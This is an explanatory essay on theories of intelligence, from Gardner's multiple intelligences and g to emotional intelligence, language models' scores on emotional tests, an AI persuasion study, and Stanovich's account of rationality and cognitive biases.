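Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected this approach in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He thought intelligence tests covered too few abilities, and looked for evidence elsewhere. His evidence that an ability is a separate intelligence includes brain damage that destroys it but spares other abilities, and children who are prodigies in it but ordinary in everything else. According to Fandom's psychology wiki, his other criteria are an evolutionary history, a distinct path of development in children, a core set of mental operations, a system of symbols (such as musical notation), and support from experiments and psychological tests.

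Gardner holds that eight abilities meet these criteria. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter he wrote with Davis, Christodoulou and colleagues, calls them "relatively autonomous". The word "relatively" makes the theory harder to test. Completely independent intelligences would be uncorrelated, but Gardner doesn't say how large a correlation relative autonomy allows.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published a direct test of the theory in 2006, in an article titled *Beyond g*. Visser reports in her thesis of the same title that 200 people took two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability.

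| Gardner's intelligence | Skill with | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | words | positive |
| Logical-mathematical | numbers and logic | positive |
| Spatial | shapes and positions | positive |
| Naturalistic | recognising and classifying living things | positive |
| Interpersonal | other people | positive |
| Intrapersonal | understanding oneself | positive for one test, not significant for the other |
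| Musical | pitch, rhythm and melody | not significant |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | movement | not significant |

Factor analysis of the tests produced a large general factor. The two highest loadings came from a test of mathematical reasoning and a task of sorting things into categories. Gardner's theory assigns these to two different intelligences. RIOT IQ's *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences* calls such correlations the most damaging evidence against the theory. RIOT IQ sells intelligence tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the results count against Gardner's theory on one of his own criteria.

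Gardner knew about the positive correlations long before this study. Another RIOT IQ article, *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind*, quotes him acknowledging them and accuses him of dismissing the evidence. He argued that most tests depend heavily on language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure, so someone good at those two will do well even on a test of spatial or musical ability, and the scores will correlate although the underlying abilities do not. His reply to Visser, Ashton and Vernon, *On Failing to Grasp the Core of MI Theory* (2006), also objects to the choice of tests.

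This is a reasonable worry about any written test of music. But Visser included non-verbal tests for most of the intelligences, and the purely cognitive ones still correlated with general ability. The tests of music and movement did not, which would be odd if test-taking skill produced the correlations. Gardner could still say that an hour of testing can't show how well someone composes a quartet or calms a frightened child. That may be true, but then nobody can say how independent these abilities are until there is a better way to measure them.

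The evidence from brain damage is compatible with the correlations. Cars with good brakes tend to have good lights, yet either can fail without the other. Similarly, Gardner may be right that the mind has separable parts, even though people who are strong in one of the cognitive parts tend to be strong in the others.

### Sternberg's practical intelligence

Robert Sternberg proposed three intelligences instead of eight. Analytic intelligence is what ordinary tests measure, creative intelligence produces new ideas, and practical intelligence deals with everyday problems that have no single right answer. Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, describes how Sternberg and his colleagues developed tests for creative and practical intelligence. In one creativity test, students make up a caption for a cartoon.

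Sternberg's work on practical intelligence dealt mainly with tacit knowledge, which people need at work but nobody teaches them. For instance, a manager might have to choose among several ways of handling a colleague who takes credit for other people's work. He claimed that practical intelligence is general, differs from g, and predicts success in life at least as well as g does.

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of g, criticized this claim in *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory* (2003). She argued that it rested on a small number of poorly documented studies in five occupations and on selective reporting of their results. She also thought that even good results would not have been enough to support it, because knowing how to get on in one occupation is not a general ability. A test of tacit knowledge for managers doesn't show whether the same people would have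 learned the unwritten rules of an army or a university.

Practical knowledge can still matter a lot if her criticism is right. A manager who knows how to handle colleagues has an advantage over an equally bright newcomer. But to establish a second general ability, Sternberg would have to show that people who quickly pick up the unwritten rules of one job also do so in very different jobs, and that g doesn't explain why.

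### Gould's objection

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a more basic objection to g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He was writing against attempts to rank people and races by a single inborn intelligence, and argued that Spearman's followers had treated a statistic as a real thing, a mistake philosophers call reification. Gould pointed out that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese and the weight of his pet turtle would all correlate strongly over ten years. A statistician could extract a general factor from them, but that factor would not be what caused them to rise.

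Gould also argued that one can accept the mathematics without accepting g. One can describe a town's position equally accurately by how far north and east it is or by how far north-east and north-west it is. Factor analysis allows a similar choice of axes. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone chose different axes from Spearman's and got a handful of separate abilities with no general factor.

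The choice of axes turned out to matter less than Gould suggested. Thurstone's separate abilities described the data best when he allowed them to correlate with one another, and once they correlate, a general factor can summarise them just as it summarises the tests. The general factor also depends little on which tests the psychologist picks, provided they are numerous and varied. Johnson and Bouchard cite a study in which three different sets of tests gave general factors that were "completely correlated".

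The factor also predicts outcomes outside the testing room, and Gignac and Szodorai list school results, occupation, income and length of life. But g can predict these outcomes without being a distinct thing in the brain. An inflation rate, for example, summarises thousands of prices and helps to predict wage claims, though it is not itself the price of anything. It is real in the sense that prices do tend to rise together.

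Spearman warned in 1904 that "thingness" has "no place in strict natural science". He later ignored his own advice and, as Science News' *Essence of g* recounts, thought that g tapped into a kind of "mental energy". By contrast, Arthur Jensen, who defended g for decades, thought it was a misunderstanding to call g a psychological process, because a process can be studied in a single person. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered a great deal about memory by testing only himself, but he could never have found g that way, because it appears only in comparisons between people.

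Gould was right to object when people treat g as a substance that some have more of than others. But if he meant that g is just an artefact of the mathematical method, he was wrong, because the correlations it summarises appear whichever method researchers use.

### Correlations without a common cause

A single underlying ability could explain why scores on different tests correlate. For much of the twentieth century, the main rival explanation was a theory by the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who thought that each test draws on a large sample of small, unrelated mental processes. Suppose there are a hundred such processes and each test uses fifty of them, picked at random. Two tests will then share about twenty-five, half of what each one uses, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though the processes are unrelated.

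Critics of Thomson's theory pointed out that some very narrow tests, which should use few processes, have high loadings on g. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one ability and leaves the rest intact, whereas the theory implies that damage would affect scores on many tests at once.

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to develop good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies make better use of memory. They compare this to a lake. Lakes with clear water may also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants, but an ecologist would explain this by how the parts of the lake affect one another, without looking for a hidden quality of "lake goodness".

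They borrowed the mathematics from ecology as well:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i \left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i} \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

The left-hand side is how fast ability i is growing. Its present level is x, and a sets the speed of growth. K is the level the ability would reach without help, which depends on such things as the brain tissue that serves it. M is how much each of the other abilities helps. Growth stops when

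$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

Suppose a child has sixteen abilities, each with a limit of 3, and every link between them has a strength of 0.05. Each ability then reaches 12, because 3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12 = 12. A second child is identical except that her limit for memory is 4. Her memory reaches 13.1, and her other fifteen abilities reach 12.2. She will do better on every test, although the two children differ only in their limit for memory.

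Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a thousand people in this way, choosing each person's sixteen limits independently. The correlations between abilities were close to zero without links and close to 0.5 with links of 0.05. In the linked simulation, a single general factor fitted the scores well, although the simulation contained no general ability. A single factor also fitted well when they removed the links and gave each person correlated limits, which is roughly what believers in a general ability suppose. Stronger links within groups of abilities produced several broad factors with g above them, as in Carroll's layers.

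In the simplest case, mutualism and a single general factor are statistically equivalent, so test scores from one point in time can't show which is correct. Data on how children develop are more informative. A classic study by Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between test results in the first three years of life and results at eighteen. That fits mutualism, in which a child's starting point has no influence on the final level, but it could also be because tests for babies are very different from tests for adults.

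Training studies seem to count against mutualism, which implies that a better memory should help other abilities grow. Gignac and Szodorai describe a student who practised until he could repeat 106 digits after hearing them, when most adults manage about seven. Such gains hardly ever spread, and in one experiment people who trained on digits did not even improve at remembering letters. However, a person can learn tricks for remembering digits without improving the memory he uses for anything else. The links in the simulation are also weak and work throughout childhood, so a few hundred hours of practice may be a poor test of them.

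In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), van der Maas, Kan and colleagues later treated intelligence more generally as a network of connected abilities. Neither mutualism nor any rival theory has won general acceptance, and they could all be partly true. For example, good health and good schooling may help all of a child's abilities, and those abilities may then help one another.

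### What the correlations among people imply for machines

All these explanations concern people, who have similar brains, grow up over about twenty years and mostly go to school. Machines develop differently, so correlations among people can't show that a machine's abilities must rise together. A person who is very good at arithmetic is somewhat more likely to have a good vocabulary, but a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone and has no vocabulary.

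Abilities that are correlated within a generation don't always rise together from one generation to the next. The political scientist James Flynn studied how American children's test scores changed between 1947 and 2002. On a test that asks how two things are alike, the average rose by about 24 IQ points, but on arithmetic it rose by only about 2. Children who were good at one of these tests still tended to be good at the other. Both can be true because a correlation depends on how people rank against one another, and the ranking can stay the same while the average rises much more on one test than on the other.

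A machine could surpass people in every ability even if human abilities are many and separate. If Gardner were completely right and the eight intelligences had nothing to do with one another, developers might have to work on them one at a time, which could take longer, but the machine could still become better than every person at each of the eight. Similarly, a robot could in principle win all ten events of a decathlon whether or not the best sprinters also tend to throw well.

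Whether a machine's abilities improve together depends on how people build and train it. Connecting a calculator to a language model can improve its arithmetic alone, while training the model on more varied material may improve many skills at once. Researchers can learn which happens more often only by testing machines, and they have begun to look for common factors in the scores of AI models.

An IQ score is less informative for a machine than for a person. A person's IQ of 130 is informative because people with that score tend to be good at many things the test did not include. Psychologists established this by studying people, so it may not hold for machines. If a machine answers the same questions correctly, researchers still have to test its other abilities separately.

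### Success at novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai want psychologists and computer scientists to use one definition for both people and machines. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. For artificial intelligence, they replace the person with an artificial system, and perception and thought with computational algorithms.

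They say "maximal" because people don't always use the ability they have. A clever student who makes no effort is still clever. They require novelty to separate intelligence from achievement and expertise, which come from instruction and practice. The student who could repeat 106 digits had become an expert at it, so his score was no longer a good guide to how he would cope with an unfamiliar task. To measure intelligence, they would give everyone the same unfamiliar task with the same instructions and mark the answers against an objective standard.

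Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, but Gignac and Szodorai object that it doesn't say the goals must be new. They criticise Chollet for reducing intelligence to learning, which is only one of the broad abilities in the layered model. This is not quite fair, because Chollet means acquiring any skill, including skill at reasoning. The broad ability in the model, which psychologists call learning efficiency, is mostly about storing new information, such as which name goes with which face.

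They concluded in 2024 that, by their standard, most AI systems had shown achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, because developers often train systems on the kinds of question that the tests contain. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of intelligence in their sense, but that evidence is weaker because the model may have been trained on similar games. They also note that when people simply retake a well-known reasoning test, their scores rise by about two questions out of 36, although their reasoning has not improved.

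A shared definition makes it possible to ask the same question about a person and a machine, but it doesn't specify which novel goals to include or how much weight to give each.

Their proposal for artificial general intelligence is less useful for comparing a machine with people. Because g comes from comparing many people, they define AGI as whatever AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common. AGI in this sense is a property of a population of systems, so a single machine could not have it on its own, even if it surpassed every human at everything. A group of weak programs could have it if those that did well on one task also tended to do well on the others.

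## Emotional intelligence

The woman who argues superbly but misses that her husband is upset seems to lack what psychologists call emotional intelligence. In *Emotional intelligence* (1990), Salovey and Mayer defined it as the ability to keep track of one's own and other people's feelings, tell them apart, and use this information in thinking and acting. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had proposed a "social intelligence" in 1920, but he meant skill at understanding and managing people in general. Gardner's two personal intelligences also partly overlap with emotional intelligence.

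Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008) argue in *Emotional Intelligence* that people can reason about emotions, which some think of as irrational, because emotions carry information. Sadness, for instance, signals a loss and a wish for comfort or solitude. Someone who knows this can work out why a colleague has gone quiet and what might help.

In 1997 Mayer and Salovey divided emotional intelligence into four abilities: perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions. Mayer and colleagues illustrate them with a young man visiting a friend in hospital after a car accident. He perceives emotions when he notices the worry in the relatives' faces and the fear and guilty relief in himself. He uses emotions when the energy from these feelings moves him to talk to the family. He understands emotions when he recognises the family's shock as a rapid mixture of surprise and sadness, and he manages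 them when he steadies himself, asks the parents how they are holding up, and listens.

### The popular version

Most people know the term from Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence*. Noba's *Emotional Intelligence*, a teaching text, describes Goleman's model as a blend of emotional skills, ordinary cognitive intelligence and personality traits, including persistence, zeal and self-control. Goleman wrote that emotional intelligence could be as powerful as IQ, and at times more so. In 1998 he said it accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the difference between star and average performers at work. Mayer and colleagues call such claims misleading and unsupported by research. Goleman later said that people who believed emotional intelligence predicts a huge proportion of success had misunderstood his 1995 book.

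Persistence isn't a skill with emotions, though it may well help people succeed. In 1993, Mayer and Salovey distinguished mental abilities, such as knowing what another person feels, from preferences, such as extraversion. A shy person can be very good at knowing what others feel.

Many questionnaires meant to measure emotional intelligence don't make this distinction. People rate themselves on statements such as "I understand my emotions well". The woman in the example might sincerely answer "true", because someone who misses other people's moods may not realize it. In general, people's ratings of their own emotional skill don't closely match their test results.

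The questionnaires also overlap heavily with personality tests. Mayer and colleagues compare several measures with the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, which include neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress).

| Correlation with | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ability test of emotional intelligence | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
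| Bar-On questionnaire | −0.57 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Trait questionnaire (TEIQue) | −0.70 | 0.65 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| A second test of the same Big Five trait | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

People who score high on the trait questionnaire are mostly calm and sociable. Their scores correlate negatively with neuroticism, about as strongly as two neuroticism tests correlate with each other. Mayer and colleagues earn royalties from the ability test in the first row, so they have a financial interest in this comparison. But the figures for the trait questionnaire come from researchers who favour the trait approach.

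### Who decides the right answer

That ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, which has eight tasks, two for each of the four abilities. In one task, people identify the emotions in photographs of faces. In another, they answer questions about how emotions develop. To answer one of these correctly, they must choose frustration over guilt, melancholy or fatigue as the feeling most likely to lead to anger when it grows stronger and combines with a sense of injustice.

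Nobody can prove that an answer on an emotional intelligence test is correct, as they could with an answer in arithmetic. The developers of one test therefore compare people's answers with those of 21 researchers who study emotions, or with those of a large sample of the public. The two methods give similar scores, which is somewhat reassuring, though experts may share some of the public's mistakes.

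Other tests take their answers from theories of emotion. One asks whether a man called Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Its answers come from appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a particular way of judging a situation. Relief seems the obvious answer and is right for a typical case, but a real Alfonso might regret losing the only manager who knew how good his work was.

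Tests scored this way can show that a mind has reached the level of the experts, but not that it has gone beyond it. A person who understands anger better than the 21 researchers loses a mark whenever she disagrees with them, and the test gives her no way to prove them wrong, as a physicist who disagrees with all her colleagues can do by experiment.

Checking predictions against events would avoid the problem. Mayer and colleagues cite research in which people with higher scores were better at predicting how they would feel after events such as a presidential election. Their predictions were compared with how they later felt. Researchers could test a machine similarly by asking it what a particular husband is feeling and then asking him, though this works only if he knows and is willing to say.

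### Whether it counts as an intelligence

If emotional intelligence is a mental ability, people who have more of it should tend to do well on other mental tests, but the correlation shouldn't be so strong that the emotional tests merely measure general ability again. Scores on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test correlate at about 0.35 with verbal intelligence. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, nearly two in five people who are above average in verbal intelligence are below average on the emotional test.

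*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) compared several statistical models of how emotional intelligence relates to other abilities. It proposed adding emotional intelligence to the middle layer of Carroll's scheme, alongside fluid intelligence and visual processing. Once researchers correct for the imprecision of the tests, emotional intelligence correlates at roughly 0.60 with the other broad abilities in that layer. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) found further support for this view with 830 people and a different set of tests.

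The four abilities may not all deserve separate scores, however. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* concludes that only skill at regulating emotions shows enough reliable variation beyond general ability to justify one. But it also found that recognising and regulating emotions helped to predict students' grades and emotional engagement after controlling for fluid intelligence and the Big Five personality traits.

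Tests of the same emotional skill often disagree, which is a more basic weakness. Mayer and colleagues report that correlations between different tests of perceiving emotions mostly fall between 0 and 0.30. If two vocabulary tests agreed so poorly, psychologists would doubt that both measured vocabulary. Mayer and colleagues admit that this problem is unsettled.

Emotional intelligence predicts success at work only modestly. *The relation between emotional intelligence and job performance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found correlations of 0.24 to 0.30 with job performance, after statistical corrections. Squaring these correlations shows that emotional intelligence accounts for 6 to 9 per cent of the variance in performance, far below Goleman's figure of 90 per cent.

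Even this modest link could arise because people with high scores are also brighter or more conscientious. The meta-analysis therefore tested how much each kind of measure improves predictions based on cognitive ability and the Big Five. Questionnaires improved them more than ability tests did, which is awkward for the view that emotional intelligence is an ability. But *Why Does Self-Reported Emotional Intelligence Predict Job Performance?*, a later meta-analysis, calls the strong results for questionnaires problematic because the evidence is limited and it is unclear what the questionnaires measure. A confident salesman may rate his own emotional skills highly and sell a lot without being especially good at reading his customers.

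Ability tests of emotional intelligence improve some predictions. In one study that Mayer and colleagues cite, the tests accounted for 1 to 6 per cent of the variance in psychiatric symptoms after the researcher controlled for the Big Five personality traits. Mayer and colleagues chose the study as one of several examples of positive findings, so it may overstate how well the tests predict.

### Reading feelings, having them and caring

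Intelligence in the AI researchers' sense includes skill with emotions, because many goals depend on other people. A negotiator who can't tell that the other side feels humiliated may lose a treaty that both sides wanted. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes social skills. People may think the AI researchers' sense leaves out emotional intelligence because, in everyday speech, an "emotionally intelligent" person also has warm feelings and cares about others.

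Suppose a fraudster notices that a widow is lonely. He works out that she misses being asked for advice, and he asks for hers several times before he mentions his investment fund. He has read her emotions and influenced them expertly, and he doesn't care about her. Her son loves her, but whenever he phones he says the wrong thing. The fraudster has more emotional intelligence than the son by Mayer and Salovey's definition, which describes managing emotions as a way to attain goals and doesn't require those goals to be kind.

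Caring about others therefore belongs with an agent's goals, which skill doesn't determine. A machine that surpassed everyone at reading and influencing emotions could use that skill to comfort the widow or to rob her. In people, emotional skill and caring are weakly connected. Scores on the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test correlate at 0.28 with agreeableness and at −0.27 with a measure of fighting and vandalism. These correlations don't guarantee a similar connection in machines, which have a different history.

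Emotional intelligence is hard to separate completely from having emotions, because Salovey and Mayer's definition includes one's own feelings. An agent that feels nothing has no emotions to use or manage, so it can't fully meet the definition, but it could still have all the abilities that concern other people's emotions. The missing abilities would affect its results only if it couldn't get the same benefits in another way. For example, fear makes a walker pay attention to the edge of a cliff, but a robot could do the same because its software prioritizes dangers.

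### Language models take the tests

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five ability tests to six language models in December 2024 and January 2025. The models included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and each took every test ten times. The models got 81 per cent right on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of the tests.

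Two of the tests are about what a character in a short story feels. The other three are about how best to deal with an emotion, one's own or someone else's. In one question, a colleague bursts into tears as he tells you he is losing his job and you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You can listen until he is calmer and risk being late, cancel the meeting and take him for coffee, put him off until another day, bring him along to plan the handover, or cancel the meeting and start the handover at once. The developers chose the right answer by applying a theory of when to accommodate, collaborate, compromise, compete or avoid a conflict.

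The human scores set a low standard. They came from Australian undergraduates on two tests (112 on one and 200 on the other), 180 online workers on a third, and students and university staff on the remaining two. None of these groups consisted of therapists or diplomats. The models outscored ordinary people, but they might not have outscored people who are exceptionally good with emotions. All six models are now old, though, and later ones are much stronger in general.

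The complete questions for three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen them during training, and memory could explain part of the result. Schlegel and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, because they also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new questions and define the right answers. Inventing a new emotional situation with a defensible answer takes more than remembering old ones. They gave the new and original versions to 467 people in all, who found them equally difficult, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. However, the new questions differed slightly from the originals in clarity and realism, among other things, and ChatGPT-4 had received the right answers to the original questions it had got wrong.

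These tests leave out much of what emotional skill requires. They describe each situation in words, so test-takers don't have to notice a tightened jaw or a long pause. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which other AI systems recognised emotions in video and sound as accurately as people do. But a system that can recognise a frown in a recording may still miss an important one during an argument.

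Knowing the best response is also different from giving it. In one test scenario, you have just finished an important project when your boss complains that you neglected others, and you are very irritated. A good answer is to think about the client's praise. Someone can choose that answer and still send their own boss a furious email that afternoon. The test measures knowledge of how to calm down, in both people and machines, though a machine may not feel irritation at all.

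According to Schlegel and colleagues, raters judged an early version of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions in an online medical forum to be more empathetic than physicians' answers. But the raters were judging written answers, and a doctor at a bedside also has to adjust what she says as the patient reacts.

### Persuasion in conversation

Persuading someone in conversation requires adapting to their replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. Participants first rated how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted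 with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the ten positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win a prize of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point.

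| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a four-round tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 318 humans was, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's average.

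In the last experiment, 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations as they were. This matters because donating costs people money, unlike changing a rating on a scale.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come mostly from how much information it could supply. It had instructions to persuade by providing information, and its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of about the same length and at about the same speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

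For the claim that a machine can outdo people at changing minds by text, its speed counts as part of its ability, since a campaign would have no reason to slow it down. The experiment offers little support for the claim that the machine understands people's feelings better than the best humans do, because a persuader can win by knowing more about housing policy without noticing that the other person is afraid of losing her home. Even so, a tie with coached champions at human speed is a remarkable result for a machine.

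The human experts were also at a disadvantage because they could only type, while debaters and canvassers normally use their voices and faces. The result might be different on a doorstep, where a canvasser can see when someone is about to end the conversation. Participants in the policy experiments gave their second rating right after the conversation, so that rating doesn't show whether they still agreed a month later.

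### Whether feeling is necessary

One objection is that a machine without feelings can only imitate emotional understanding. On this view, a language model that writes a perfect letter of condolence has recombined what grieving people have written, and doesn't know what grief is any more than a recording of a sob is sad. Neither these results nor better test scores can refute this objection, because a perfect imitation would earn the same scores.

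The objection may be right about what the machine experiences. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can diagnose one, predict when the pain will come and relieve it, but she doesn't know exactly how it feels. She has at least felt other pains, and a machine may never have felt anything. Whether it has matters a great deal in deciding if we owe it any consideration, and if "understanding" is the right word for what it does.

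It is less clear that the objection affects performance. People probably use their own feelings to work out other people's, so someone who has felt jealous can recognise jealousy in a friend who denies it. If a machine has no equally good method, it should make mistakes that people don't make, especially in situations that nobody has written about. Questions with textbook answers are unlikely to reveal these mistakes. A better test would be for a stranger to talk with the machine at length about an unusual family quarrel and then say whether it understood what hurt him.

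Sometimes, though, feeling is part of what a person wants. If the widow wants a friend who is sad with her, a machine that feels nothing can't be that friend, even if it convinces her that it is. Such a machine might choose its words better than an ordinary kind neighbour, but it would still fall short of the neighbour at something people value highly.

Most of the goals people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence can be achieved without feeling anything. A charity receives the same donation whether or not the fundraiser felt compassion, and a treaty can end a war even if the mediator felt nothing. A machine that talks a widow out of her savings leaves her as poor as a human fraudster would.

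## Rationality as something other than intelligence

People often divide intelligence into emotional, rational and instinctive kinds. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West think IQ tests miss much of the rational kind, even though it sounds like what the tests measure. In *What intelligence tests miss* (2014), they argue that the tests also leave out important parts of thinking itself. They note that critics usually accuse the tests of leaving out empathy, morality or social skill, as if the tests covered thinking well enough.

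Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given what one believes. A gambler who knows the odds at roulette, wants to keep his flat and bets the rent money anyway has sound beliefs but acts against his goals. A woman who takes a worthless remedy because she expects it to cure her acts sensibly given her belief, but the belief doesn't fit the evidence.

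### A positive test

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began cataloguing people's errors of judgement in the early 1970s, and psychologists have since turned many of these errors into test questions. Stanovich and West use one in which a virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of people who don't have the virus. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is he to have the virus?

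The commonest answer is 95 per cent, and medical staff often go wrong as well. The correct answer is about 2 per cent. If a clinic tests 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. Of the other 999, 5 per cent, or about 50 people, test positive by mistake. That makes 51 positive results, of which only one is right. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

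$$P(\text{virus} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

The top of the fraction is the share of the population that has the virus and tests positive, and the bottom is the share that tests positive for any reason.

People who say 95 per cent have probably confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative, which is 95 per cent, with the chance that a person who tests positive is infected. The second figure also depends on the base rate, which is how common the virus is in the group tested. If 1 in 10 people had it, the same test would give 100 correct positives and 45 false ones per 1,000 people, so a positive result would mean a 69 per cent chance of infection.

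Stanovich and West attribute mistakes like this one mainly to missing knowledge, since the arithmetic is easy for anyone who has learned to take the base rate into account. They attribute mistakes on a different puzzle to people's reluctance to think. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence. Many people say 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the two together £1.20. Large numbers of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got this wrong, although they could certainly have done the sum.

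Knowledge can also make people less rational. Someone who has studied astrology for years knows more than someone who hasn't, but will probably make worse predictions if she relies on it.

### The three-part model

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, set out the model of the mind that Stanovich uses to explain such mistakes.

| Part of the mind | What it covers | How people differ in it |
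|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | automatic reactions, including instincts and habits | relatively little |
| Algorithmic | holding back an automatic reaction and working through alternatives | fluid intelligence |
| Reflective | goals, and the tendency to stop, think and weigh evidence | thinking dispositions |

When someone reads the bat-and-ball puzzle, "10 pence" comes to mind automatically. Whether she checks it depends on her reflective mind, which includes tendencies such as gathering information before deciding, looking for other points of view, and holding opinions only as strongly as the evidence warrants. To check it, she has to set the tempting answer aside and imagine the ball at another price, without confusing what she imagines with what she knows. According to Stanovich's *Rationality and the reflective mind*, keeping imagined situations separate in this way is the main job of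 the algorithmic mind.

IQ tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind. Test-takers are told to think hard, and the questions don't usually suggest an attractive wrong answer, so the scores give little information about who would stop to think without being told.

The model changes the everyday contrast between instinct and reason. It puts instinct in the same part of the mind as trained intuition, habit and some emotional processes, because all of these run automatically once triggered. It also splits reason into the ability to think something through and the inclination to do so. People describe someone with plenty of the ability but little of the inclination as clever but foolish.

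Automatic reactions are not irrational in themselves. Evans and Stanovich say these reactions work well in a "benign" environment, where familiar cues are reliable and nobody is exploiting them. A supermarket is less benign, because its managers may arrange the shelves to take advantage of shoppers' habits. Deliberate thought is not always rational either, since a person can use it to find excuses for what he already believes. Evans and Stanovich therefore apply the word "rational" only to whole people. A person's ability to recognise faces can be efficient or inefficient, but it makes no sense to call it irrational.

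Experiments on logic support the distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. Consider these two arguments, which Evans used with two colleagues in 1983:

- No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No millionaires are hard workers. Some rich people are hard workers. Therefore, some millionaires are not rich people.

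The arguments about cigarettes and millionaires have the same logical form, and neither is valid. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises of the cigarette argument could be true and its conclusion false. But 71 per cent of participants accepted the cigarette argument, whose conclusion is true, and only 10 per cent accepted the one about millionaires.

Psychologists call this belief bias. It gets stronger when people have to hurry or keep something else in mind. People who are hurried rely more on whether the conclusion sounds true, as one would expect if an automatic response remains when deliberate thought is cut short. If hurrying only made the task harder, they should guess more and make random mistakes. The case for dividing deliberate thought itself into two parts depends instead on whether people who are good at reasoning also tend to use it.

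Evans and Stanovich also describe deliberate thinking as a new mind that humans developed alongside an older one based on instinct and association. The three parts of their model are levels of control and don't have to be separate layers of brain tissue. The model therefore doesn't depend on MacLean's discredited theory of a three-layered brain, though it sounds similar.

### Biases that clever people share

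*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. In a further experiment, people of higher ability were better at avoiding some other biases. The table lists some biases of each kind, with everyday examples.

| Bias | Example | Related to cognitive ability? |
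|---|---|---|
| Myside bias | judging evidence by whether it favours one's own side | no |
| Framing | accepting an operation that 90% survive, but refusing one that kills 10% | no |
| Sunk cost | sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive | no |
| Denominator neglect | preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | yes |
| Belief bias | accepting the argument about cigarettes | yes |
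| Probability matching | varying one's predictions when one of them is always the best bet | yes |

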